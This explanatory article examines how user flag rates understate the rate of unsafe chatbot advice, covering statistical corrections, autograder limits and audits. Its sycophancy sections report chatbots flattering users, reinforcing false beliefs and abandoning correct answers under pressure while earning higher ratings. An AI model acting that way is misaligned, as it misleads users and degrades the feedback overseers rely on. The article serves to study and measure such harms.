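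In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher for quality than the human advice, a difference about twice as large as the effect of the label. The researchers had picked the most human-sounding texts from each source, so the gap may not hold for ordinary chatbot replies. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also found that people preferred AI replies to human ones, even when they knew which were which.

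Labels also affect how people rate replies about their own lives. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote about a complex situation they were facing. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but people rated a reply lower when it was labeled as AI.

In their four studies, Wenger and colleagues told people truthfully who had written the replies and let them choose between human and AI sources. People chose humans more often, but those who chose AI rated the replies higher and felt more heard than those who chose humans. People who picked the AI may already have been more open to it, so this is not a fair comparison of the two. Still, the studies show that a person can feel understood by a reply they know a machine wrote.

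Mental Health America's users also knew from the consent form that AI had generated their suggestions. Sharma and colleagues never varied this disclosure, so it may have lowered the relatability scores a little. But it can't explain the result of the emotion trial, because both groups read the same form.

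## How flags are turned into an estimated rate

A flag rate is the number of flagged units divided by the number of units counted. The unit can be a single output, a conversation or a person. The Mental Health America study counted suggestions, and people flagged 301 of 46,593, a flag rate of about 0.65%. The fault rate is the share of suggestions that had a fault, whether or not anyone flagged them. To estimate it from the flag rate, a researcher needs to know how often people flag faulty suggestions and how often they flag sound ones.

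### The interval around 0.65%

If the tool had shown people another 46,593 suggestions, they would probably have flagged a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval allows for this kind of chance variation. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. For a flag rate f among n units, the usual approximation is

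f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

The square root is the standard error. Here it is 0.037 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.57% to 0.72%.

The interval is narrow because n is large, but it covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for suggestions missing from the count. Including those seen by people who left early could lower the flag rate to about 0.35%, well below the interval.

The formula also assumes that one flag has no bearing on another. Each person saw three suggestions by default, and someone who dislikes one may well dislike the other two, so three suggestions shown to one person provide less information than three shown to different people. A common adjustment multiplies the width of the interval by

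√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of outputs per person and ρ is the correlation between flags from the same person. If flags are unrelated, ρ is 0 and nothing changes. If everyone flags either all three suggestions or none, ρ is 1 and the interval becomes 1.73 times as wide, or 0.52% to 0.77%. That is the worst case for three suggestions each, so clustering matters little here. It matters more in long conversations. With 20 replies per person and a correlation of only 0.2, the interval would be 2.2 times as wide.

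Researchers with the raw data can calculate the interval without guessing ρ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers, used a cluster bootstrap. A computer drew 82 papers at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the data for each paper together, then recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gave the interval. For flags, the computer would draw people instead of papers. Nobody can do this from the published Mental Health America figures, because they don't show how many people the 301 flags came from.

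### When there are no flags

If nobody flags anything, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though a fault were impossible. The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If each output has probability p of drawing a flag, the probability of no flags in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this probability 5%:

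(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation is good when n is above about 30.

None of the 301 flagged suggestions mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/46,593, or 1 in 15,531. This limit covers only suggestions that mention self-harm and that someone flags. If people flag only half of the suggestions that mention self-harm, the limit on how often the tool shows them doubles to about 1 in 7,800.

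The gap between flags and faults can be much larger. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, so the rule of three would put the flag rate below 3%. But people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The check flagged a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use those notes.

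Drug regulators are wary of voluntary reports for a similar reason. Once a drug is on sale, patients and doctors can report side effects. The reporting rate is the number of reports divided by the estimated number of people taking the drug. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use this rate to classify how common a side effect is. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials, the guidance recommends dividing 3 by the number of patients studied. This can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is, but researchers know how many patients they studied.

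### What a trial with 81 people can establish

In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues had two team members read each of the 2,207 replies that the AI version of Woebot generated during a two-week trial. They looked for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none. By the rule of three, such failures should occur in fewer than 0.14% of replies, or about 1 in 740.

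Those replies went to only 81 people, so the upper limit per person is 3/81, or 3.7%. This limit is safer to rely on than the limit per reply if failures depend on who is writing, as they may when someone has an unusual illness or phrases things oddly. A failure that affects 1 person in 100 has a 44% chance of never appearing among 81 people, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 92% chance.

When a study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Reading every reply is far more thorough than waiting for flags. But the researchers in the Woebot study all worked for the company that made Woebot, and they didn't measure how many failures their reviewers might miss.

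They also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was considering it with a plan or intent. During the trial, the software checked each message for signs that the person might harm themselves or someone else, and offered helplines instead of passing such messages to the model. It did this 19 times, for 17 of the 81 people. These sensible precautions mean the 2,207 replies include few or none of those most likely to do serious harm.

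The reviewers considered four other replies undesirable, though they broke none of the rules. In three, the model answered one user in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had said only that they felt "hungover", and the model replied that this could mean "having a good time and creating memories". This was assumptive because the user hadn't said they enjoyed the evening, but it passed because the rules didn't cover wrong guesses about the user. The four replies were 0.18% of the total, but they affected two of the 81 people, or 2.5%.

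### Counting replies or people

The choice of unit made an even larger difference in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with health, work or relationships. The researchers judged 0.09% of the model's replies to be potentially harmful and blocked them. Without the blocking, 22 people, or 0.96% of participants, would have seen at least one such reply.

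The second figure is more than ten times the first because each person received several replies. If a share r of replies is harmful and harmful replies occur independently, the probability that someone meets at least one in k replies is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 0.09% and k at 11, this comes to about 1%, close to the trial's figure. With 1,000 replies, or roughly three a day for a year, it comes to 59%. That is only a rough guide to a regular user's risk, because harmful replies probably cluster among people with riskier problems, and many everyday requests carry almost no risk. But a developer who reports only the rate per reply leaves out the cumulative risk, which matters most to a frequent user.

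The figure for people is also less precise because it is based on only 22 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### How the UK trial screened for harm

In the UK trial, an autograder checked every reply before participants saw it, so they didn't have to flag anything. When the autograder flagged a reply as harmful, the software discarded it and generated another. After the trial, the researchers read the flagged replies themselves to arrive at the 0.09% rate.

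Nine professionals, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, helped write the autograder's rules for grading advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). GPT-4 then generated about 6,700 requests for advice, with replies meant to fall at different levels. Two experts graded each reply, and a third stepped in when their grades were more than one point apart. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on these grades to create the autograder. It correctly separated safe replies (levels 0 and 1) from harmful ones (levels 3 and 4) in 96% of 440 test examples.

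Real conversations were probably harder to grade than the test, which left out all replies at level 2, the middle of the scale. The researchers had also dropped the examples on which the experts disagreed most, and the experts disagreed a great deal. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.35 for medical advice and 0.11 for mental health. When a version of the model had to choose among all five levels, it was right 70% of the time.

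The 96% also combines two kinds of error, harmful replies that the autograder passed and safe replies that it flagged. If it had flagged 4% of safe replies in the trial, it would have flagged about 1 reply in 25, over 40 times the 0.09% that the researchers reported. So either the researchers rejected nearly all of its flags, or it flagged far less than 4% of safe replies in real conversations.

Reading the flagged replies can remove false alarms, but it can't reveal harm in replies that the autograder passed. If the autograder caught 96% of harmful replies, the true rate was still about 0.09%. The true rate was 0.18% if it caught half and 0.45% if it caught a fifth. In that last case, the autograder would have blocked only a fifth of the harmful replies, so nearly 4% of participants might have received a harmful reply, assuming the missed replies were spread among people in much the same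 way as the caught ones.

The autograder would have had particular trouble with advice that is harmful only because of something the user hasn't mentioned, such as a training plan for someone with chest pain. The 96% also gives little indication of how the autograder would handle generic advice, because the researchers filtered out examples that were vague or "overly generic" before the experts graded anything. Luettgau and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that AI advice is safe in general.

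### Correcting for faults that nobody flags

Medical tests can miss cases and raise false alarms, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for these errors in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction step by step, and the same steps work for flags.

Some flags fall on faulty outputs and the rest on sound ones. Let π be the fault rate, s the flagging sensitivity (the probability that a faulty output gets a flag) and q the false flag probability (the probability that a sound output gets one). The flag rate f is then

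f = πs + (1 − π)q

Collecting the terms that contain π gives f = q + π(s − q), and therefore

π = (f − q)/(s − q)

If people flag 5% of faulty suggestions and 0.1% of sound ones, a flag rate of 0.65% implies a fault rate of 0.0055/0.049, or about 11%. In the Mental Health America study, this would mean roughly 5,200 suggestions were faulty and people would have flagged 260 of them. The other 41 flags would have been on sound ones.

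Nobody has measured either probability for the "Flag inappropriate" button, so 11% is an illustration, not an estimate. The table shows the fault rates that other assumptions would imply.

| Flagging sensitivity | No false flags | False flag probability 0.1% | False flag probability 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 61% | 29% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

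The interval around the flag rate contributes very little to this spread in the estimated rate. If the sensitivity were exactly 5% and the false flag probability exactly 0.1%, the estimated rate would be 11%, with an interval from 9.7% to 12.6%. Raising the sensitivity to 20% lowers the estimate to 2.7%.

Without assumptions about how often people flag faulty and sound suggestions, the flag rate is compatible with any fault rate. It would be 0.65% if all the suggestions were sound and people flagged 0.65% of them by mistake, or if all were faulty and people flagged only 0.65% of them. The data do rule out some combinations of flagging rates. For example, people can't have flagged more than 0.65% of both faulty and sound suggestions, because the overall rate would then have been higher. When nobody has measured these rates, Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values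 and leaving out impossible combinations.

A sensitivity of 5% may be too high for bland advice. On the website that shows comments on research papers, readers voted on only 2.5% of the comments they were shown. The sensitivity is surely far higher for a suggestion that someone harm themselves. It therefore makes more sense to apply the correction to each fault separately, using only the flags for that fault. The developer would then need people to give a reason for each flag.

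The correction is also unreliable when people flag faulty outputs only slightly more often than sound ones, because s − q is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. If s and q are equal, the formula divides by zero. If nobody flags anything, as with the coffee-ordering agent, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many faults there are.

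Low rates are hard to correct even when the test is good. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave negative results for 96.9% of uninfected people. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty arose because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. In the example for Mental Health America, the probability of flagging a sound suggestion is only 0.1%, so measuring it directly would take thousands of sound suggestions.

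### Measuring flagging sensitivity

Researchers can measure sensitivity by planting outputs they know are faulty. Suppose they add 200 very generic suggestions to a reframing tool and readers flag 6 of them, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If people never flagged sound suggestions and all the flags in the 0.65% were for genericness, between 10% and 47% of suggestions would be generic. A larger test would narrow the range, but planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones. It would also be wrong to show planted dangerous advice to distressed people, so researchers could plant it only among outputs that paid reviewers read.

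Having two people review the same outputs independently gives an idea of how many faults both of them missed. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 80 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent. One reviewer found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The first reviewer therefore found 8 of the second's 9, or 89%, and the second found 8 of the first's 15, or 53%. If the reviewers miss defects independently, the estimated number of defective conversations is

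15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17

The two reviewers found 16 defects between them, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is likely too low, because some defects are hard for anyone to spot and both reviewers will tend to miss them. It also assumes that everything they marked was a real defect, and at least one item they disagreed on may not have been.

An autograder can review far more outputs than people can, but researchers still need human labels to measure its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten labelled examples each of correct and incorrect answers, then spending most of the remaining labelling budget on whichever kind adds more uncertainty to the final estimate.

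Even a fairly accurate autograder may be of little use for measuring rare faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two items from different reviews of a paper were similar. When tested against known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The study therefore had to set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. An autograder with the same false alarm rate couldn't measure a fault that occurs in 0.65% of outputs.

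### Auditing what nobody flagged

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Suppose a team read all 301 flagged suggestions in the Mental Health America study and a random 400 of the 46,292 unflagged ones, each with the person's thought and situation. The team judged 240 of the flagged suggestions and 32 of the unflagged ones to be faulty. Since 32 is 8% of 400, the team would estimate that about 3,700 of all the unflagged suggestions were faulty.

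| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 61 | 301 |
| Unflagged (estimated from the sample) | 3,703 | 42,589 | 46,292 |
| Total | 3,943 | 42,650 | 46,593 |

The estimated fault rate is 3,943/46,593, or 8.5%. The team can also calculate the two probabilities the correction requires. The flagging sensitivity is 240/3,943, or 6.1%, and the false flag probability is 61/42,650, or 0.14%.

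With only 32 faults in the sample, the fault rate could be from about 6% to 12%. That range is still much narrower than the one in the earlier table, and getting it would take only 701 readings. However, the estimate would cover only the faults that auditors can recognise. They could spot a suggestion that repeats "I'm a failure", but might not know when a suggestion rests on a wrong guess about someone's family.

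The study of the Parkinson's chatbot included a real audit of this kind, which found critical errors in 4 of 100 conversations that a grading model had judged good. The model had not selected about 1,800 of the chatbot's conversations for review. If 4% of those also contained critical errors, that would be about 70 conversations, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from 30 to 180. The model and the users together had identified only five conversations with confirmed critical problems, roughly 6% of the estimated total with critical errors.

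A random audit works less well for very rare harms. If 1 suggestion in 5,000 could seriously hurt someone, a sample of 400 has about an 8% chance of including at least one. Auditors can improve their chances by reading more of the conversations where serious harm is most likely, such as those about medication or an abusive partner. They then have to weight each group's rate by its share of all conversations, or the estimated rate will be too high.

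## Why few flags do not show that advice is safe

The argument from few flags to safety sounds reasonable. People who get dangerous advice will object to it. They have a button for objecting, and hardly anyone presses it, so hardly any of the advice can be dangerous. The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Readers can recognise unsafe advice.
- They report what they recognise.
- The wording on the button covers the harm.
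- People who left early got advice about as safe as people who stayed.
- The average describes the people most at risk.

To flag an unsafe reply, a reader has to notice the danger, still be using the product, think the button is for this kind of problem, and bother to press it. Suppose the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 50%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The flagging sensitivity is then

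0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.042

so readers flag about 1 unsafe reply in 24. These numbers are invented, but none is especially gloomy, and the result is low because the losses multiply. For a reply that tells a distressed person to hurt themselves, the probabilities might be 95%, 90%, 95% and 60%, and readers would flag almost half of such replies. The same flag rate can therefore be decent evidence about one kind of harm and almost worthless evidence about another.

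### Whether readers can recognise unsafe advice

A parent asks how to help a constipated child, and the chatbot suggests a little water or diluted fruit juice. Babies under six months shouldn't have water, which can kill them by upsetting the balance of salts in their blood, but many parents would see nothing wrong with the advice.

That answer came from GPT-4o. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 common health questions to four chatbots in late 2024 and had doctors judge the 888 answers. The doctors rated 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, and 43.2% of those from Llama (mostly version 3.1). They rated 5.0% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe, meaning they could harm someone who acted on them. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are a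 poor guide to current chatbots.

Readers might still miss the danger, though, because people usually ask when they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong one hard to spot. The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. For example, all four chatbots struggled when asked what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, because the answer depends on how far along the pregnancy is. A missing question is hard for a reader to notice, especially when the reply is fluent and sympathetic.

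*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) tested lay readers more directly by asking participants to imagine they were the patient and rate how likely they would be to follow an answer. The average rating was 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences were not significant. Real patients might read more carefully than people imagining an illness, but they would also be more anxious for an answer.

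Mental health advice raises the same problem. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues worked with seven trained peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists, who identified 15 kinds of ethical risk across 137 sessions with chatbots acting as counsellors. The models, all now old, included GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3. In one session, a client thought her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot told her this was a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists thought this reinforced a belief a therapist would have questioned, though the client might well have heard it as kindness.

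One of the counsellors felt "knowledgeable enough" to correct the model, which they said still went wrong fairly often. Iftikhar and colleagues infer that people who don't know what poor care looks like can't correct it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on ordinary clients. In 110 of the sessions the counsellors talked about themselves, and the other 27 were simulations based on transcripts of human counselling. The list of 15 things that can go wrong also doesn't show how often they happen.

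### What a judge misses without the reader's circumstances

Experts know more about risk but usually less about the person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this missing knowledge of the person matters, using a model as the judge. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, questions about health and money that contained nothing about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice had written profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

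OpenAI's o3 model then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again for particular clients. A 5 means safe and a 3 means somewhat unsafe. The table gives the range across the three models that wrote the advice.

| Who the judge thought the advice was for | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| A generic user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| A client with low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
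| A client with medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| A client with high vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The replies were identical in every row, so the two-point drop for the most vulnerable clients comes entirely from what the judge knew. Kempermann and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to get in shape for a big event. A reply recommending a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

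A context-blind evaluator would miss that danger because the question doesn't mention anorexia. The 17-year-old knows about the treatment but may want to lose weight and be pleased to get a plan. A flag button relies on the reader seeing the risk, and a reader who has the relevant facts may still miss it.

Advice may still fall short when people supply the important facts themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the context-blind scores.

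It made no significant difference whether the added facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. But people may disclose less than they say they would. Most of the people who wrote requests for financial advice for Choukhmane and colleagues left out dollar amounts.

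The study's main weakness is its judge, whose scores Kempermann and colleagues did not validate against human experts on a large scale. A model given details of a person's debts and illnesses may mark down almost any advice to them. But the judge raised its scores for clients with low vulnerability when it had more information, so the extra information didn't simply make it harsher. The researchers trust the direction of the result more than the size of the gap, which seems right.

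### Advice for people facing abuse

Some readers know from experience when advice is dangerous. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbot advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on, harass or control them. It covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Two expert raters judged 54% to 74% of the replies unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

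These replies were often unsafe because of what they left out. A reply might recommend changing a password or getting a new phone plan without warning that an abuser who loses access may become violent or destroy evidence. The omission is easy to overlook because the advice is sound for most people worried about their accounts.

The researchers also asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be. The survivors did not find replies significantly more actionable when the experts had judged them accurate, complete and safe. Only 22 replies met that standard, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Aimee had the highest share of replies that the experts judged unsafe, but the survivors were, on average, most confident about following Aimee's advice.

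The survivors did recognize some of the risks. Fear of escalation came up 72 times in their comments, and one participant pointed out that asking for a separate phone plan could start an argument about why she wanted one. But their ratings measured whether they could follow the advice, which is different from whether it was safe. The survey had also invited them to describe any difficulties. On an ordinary chatbot, someone with the same worry might just decide not to follow the advice, and the developer would never hear about it.

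### Why people approve of replies that may harm them

People have even less reason to report a reply they like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that affirmed what they had done, and the rest to a version that did not. People who got the affirming version were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

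The researchers couldn't check who was in the wrong in each conflict, and they measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Still, a person whom the advice wrongly convinces that a quarrel was someone else's fault has no reason to flag it, and the other person in the quarrel, who may be best placed to complain, never saw it.

People can prefer agreeable replies without thinking the advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who could choose between a sycophantic chatbot and more balanced ones picked the sycophantic one because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. If a developer asked these people whether they were satisfied, many could truthfully say yes.

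In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They used instructions to make it more objective or more sycophantic, and compared these versions with the default. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The table shows how often each version's final answer was correct, and ratings from a separate study in which 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version.

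| Version | Final answers correct under pressure | Satisfaction out of 5 | Trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Default | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from default | Not significantly different from default |

Users gave the objective version, which was the most reliable, the lowest ratings, and did not mark down the sycophantic version, which would abandon almost any correct answer if pushed. However, the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks. The users discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so they had few chances to catch the sycophantic version in an error. They may also have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. The study is better evidence that approval does not track reliability than that people prefer wrong answers.

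*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, comes closest to directly comparing users' ratings with judged harm. The study used a model to find conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

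Conversations with the potential for harm don't always cause it, and some of those users may have got the help they needed. But the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs from the conversation, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

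People do give poor ratings to advice they regret, but this finding is partly a result of the method, because the model used expressions of regret as one sign of such conversations. The higher ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because someone who still holds a false belief can't object to having acquired it. All of these figures cover only people who chose to give a thumbs up or thumbs down, who may differ from the many who didn't.

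Some users notice flattery and object to it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.46% of the discussions analysed included serious concerns about it, such as the risk of validating harmful thoughts. Other users valued it as emotional support. But people who discuss flattery have noticed it, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research finding that users are unlikely to notice it when it happens.

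A person could give a conversation a thumbs-up and still flag one alarming sentence in it. But the more a harmful reply pleases its reader, the less likely the reader is to flag it, so the most persuasive bad advice can be the hardest to detect.

### What readers think the button is for

Readers who notice a problem may still not flag it. The button in the Mental Health America study was labelled "Flag inappropriate", which most people would probably take to mean offensive, sexual or cruel. That label fits a suggestion that insults the reader much better than it fits a reply about a new phone plan that omits a warning, or a reply about bleeding that doesn't ask how long someone has been pregnant. Readers who notice such omissions might reasonably think the button is for something worse.

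Readers may also be unsure whether they are entitled to call advice unsafe. A patient who thinks a dose looks high might doubt their own memory before doubting the chatbot. "This could be dangerous for me" would be a better label for such cases than "Flag inappropriate" because it refers to the reader's own situation and lets them report a suspicion. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users one of the two labels, then having experts read the flagged replies. If the new label led to more flags on replies that experts also considered unsafe, users with the old label were leaving some unsafe replies unflagged.

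Even with a perfect label, people may not flag a bad reply if they can deal with it another way. In the Mental Health America study, they could choose another suggestion without flagging anything. Ignoring bad advice solves the problem for the person using the tool, but not for the next person who gets similar advice.

### People who leave, and harm that comes later

A little under half of the people who saw suggestions in that study may have left before finishing. The safety of the suggestions they saw is unknown. If 1% of suggestions were unsafe among people who finished and 3% among people who left, the overall rate would be 1.9%, almost twice the rate among those who finished.

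People leave for many reasons, including having got what they came for, so the advice they received may have been as safe as what others received, or safer. The study's only evidence on this is that people who flagged a suggestion dropped out somewhat less often than those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. Some people may respond to a bad suggestion by leaving instead of flagging it, in which case the missing complaints would come disproportionately from those who leave. The difference could also arise because people who stay longer have more opportunities to flag.

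Medical or financial advice often does its harm after the conversation has ended. Draelos and colleagues note that patients may not realise an answer was dangerous until they have acted on it and become ill, and that after a catastrophe, nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history for the cause. A parent whose baby becomes seriously ill after drinking water may never connect the illness with a chatbot's reply from the day before. People are less likely to be able to flag advice when its outcome is worse.

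In the study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, users sent messages drafted by a chatbot to partners, former partners and relatives, then returned to say things like "I regretted it instantly". The researchers could detect this regret only because the users came back to the same conversation. Developers may be missing other cases, because someone who quarrelled with a partner over a chatbot's message and never reopened the conversation would look like a satisfied user.

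A developer could ask people a week later what they did with the advice and how it turned out. Many wouldn't answer, and those who did might differ from the rest, but the replies could include harms that people couldn't have reported on the day they got the advice.

### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 200 of them to vulnerable people. Half of those 200 are unsafe, and users flag 10 of the unsafe ones. If nobody flags anything else, the flag rate is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. A developer could truthfully report that rate even though half of the replies to vulnerable people were unsafe.

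The average flag rate can also fall while the advice becomes less safe. Suppose the other 9,800 replies get 50 flags, mostly because users find them cold or clumsy, and the developer makes the chatbot warmer and more agreeable. Most users then flag fewer replies, but the chatbot goes along with more of the vulnerable users' bad ideas.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to vulnerable people | 100 | 150 |
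| Flags on those replies | 10 | 15 |
| Flags on replies to everyone else | 50 | 20 |
| Flag rate across 10,000 replies | 0.60% | 0.35% |

The flag rate has fallen by about two-fifths, while the number of unsafe replies has risen by half. A developer who saw only the total flag rate could not detect that increase.

An evaluator's average score can also hide low scores for a small group of users. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, GPT-5's health advice averaged 5.4 for low-vulnerability clients and 3.0 for high-vulnerability clients. If 2% of its users were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, its overall average would be 5.35, only 0.05 below the average for low-vulnerability clients.

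A small percentage of users can also be a lot of people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own classifiers, which may miss some people and wrongly include others. But if the estimate is about right, all of these people could receive dangerous advice and report it, and the reports would still come from only about 0.15% of users.

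Calculating a separate flag rate for each group would help. In the first example, the rate among vulnerable people is 10 in 200, or 5%, which is fifty times the overall rate. With so few replies, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%, but even 3% should alarm any developer. The rate still understates the problem, since half the replies to this group are unsafe. The developer also has to know who is vulnerable. If users tell a tool their age and how strong their emotions are, its developer has some idea, but the developer of a general chatbot may have only the conversation to judge from.

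### Experts may flag too much

The experts' figures are not the true rates of unsafe advice either. Only one doctor judged each answer in the study by Draelos and colleagues, and the standard was strict. When someone asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, GPT-4o recommended watching the child and calling a paediatrician. The doctor objected that the child might have swallowed something else, such as a button battery, which can be fatal. That is a good reason for the chatbot to ask what the child swallowed, but a parent who followed the advice would soon reach a paediatrician who could ask the same question.

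Some expert objections also depend on contested views of what a chatbot should do. Iftikhar and colleagues count phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive empathy because, in their view, a chatbot has no self that could understand. Plenty of users find such phrases comforting and know they are talking to software. A user who doesn't flag "I understand" hasn't necessarily missed a danger.

Experts with similar training disagree even when they use the same instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to mental health questions on eight qualities. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 usually considered the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical approach, but they differed over how much risk to tolerate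 and how directive a chatbot should be.

Autograders can be too strict as well. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how chatbots handled suicide risk with clinicians' ratings. In the most common type of disagreement, clinicians rated a response as best practice and GPT-4o rated it as potentially very harmful.

These problems make it unwise to treat an expert's unsafe rate as the truth and the flag rate as an error. But there would still be reason for concern even if the experts were wrong most of the time. If nine in ten of the doctors' "unsafe" verdicts were mistaken, 0.5% of Claude's answers and about 1.35% of GPT-4o's would still have been unsafe. At those rates, a service that answers millions of health questions would give thousands of unsafe answers.

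### What flags are good for

Flags are easy to collect, come from the people who received the advice, and arrive while a product is in use. They are most useful for gross failures, such as insults, sexual content sent to a child, or an instruction to self-harm that gets past a filter. Readers can recognise these without training and are likely to think a flag button covers them. If nobody has flagged such a reply in months of wide use, that is evidence that the failure is rare, at least among people who would object to it.

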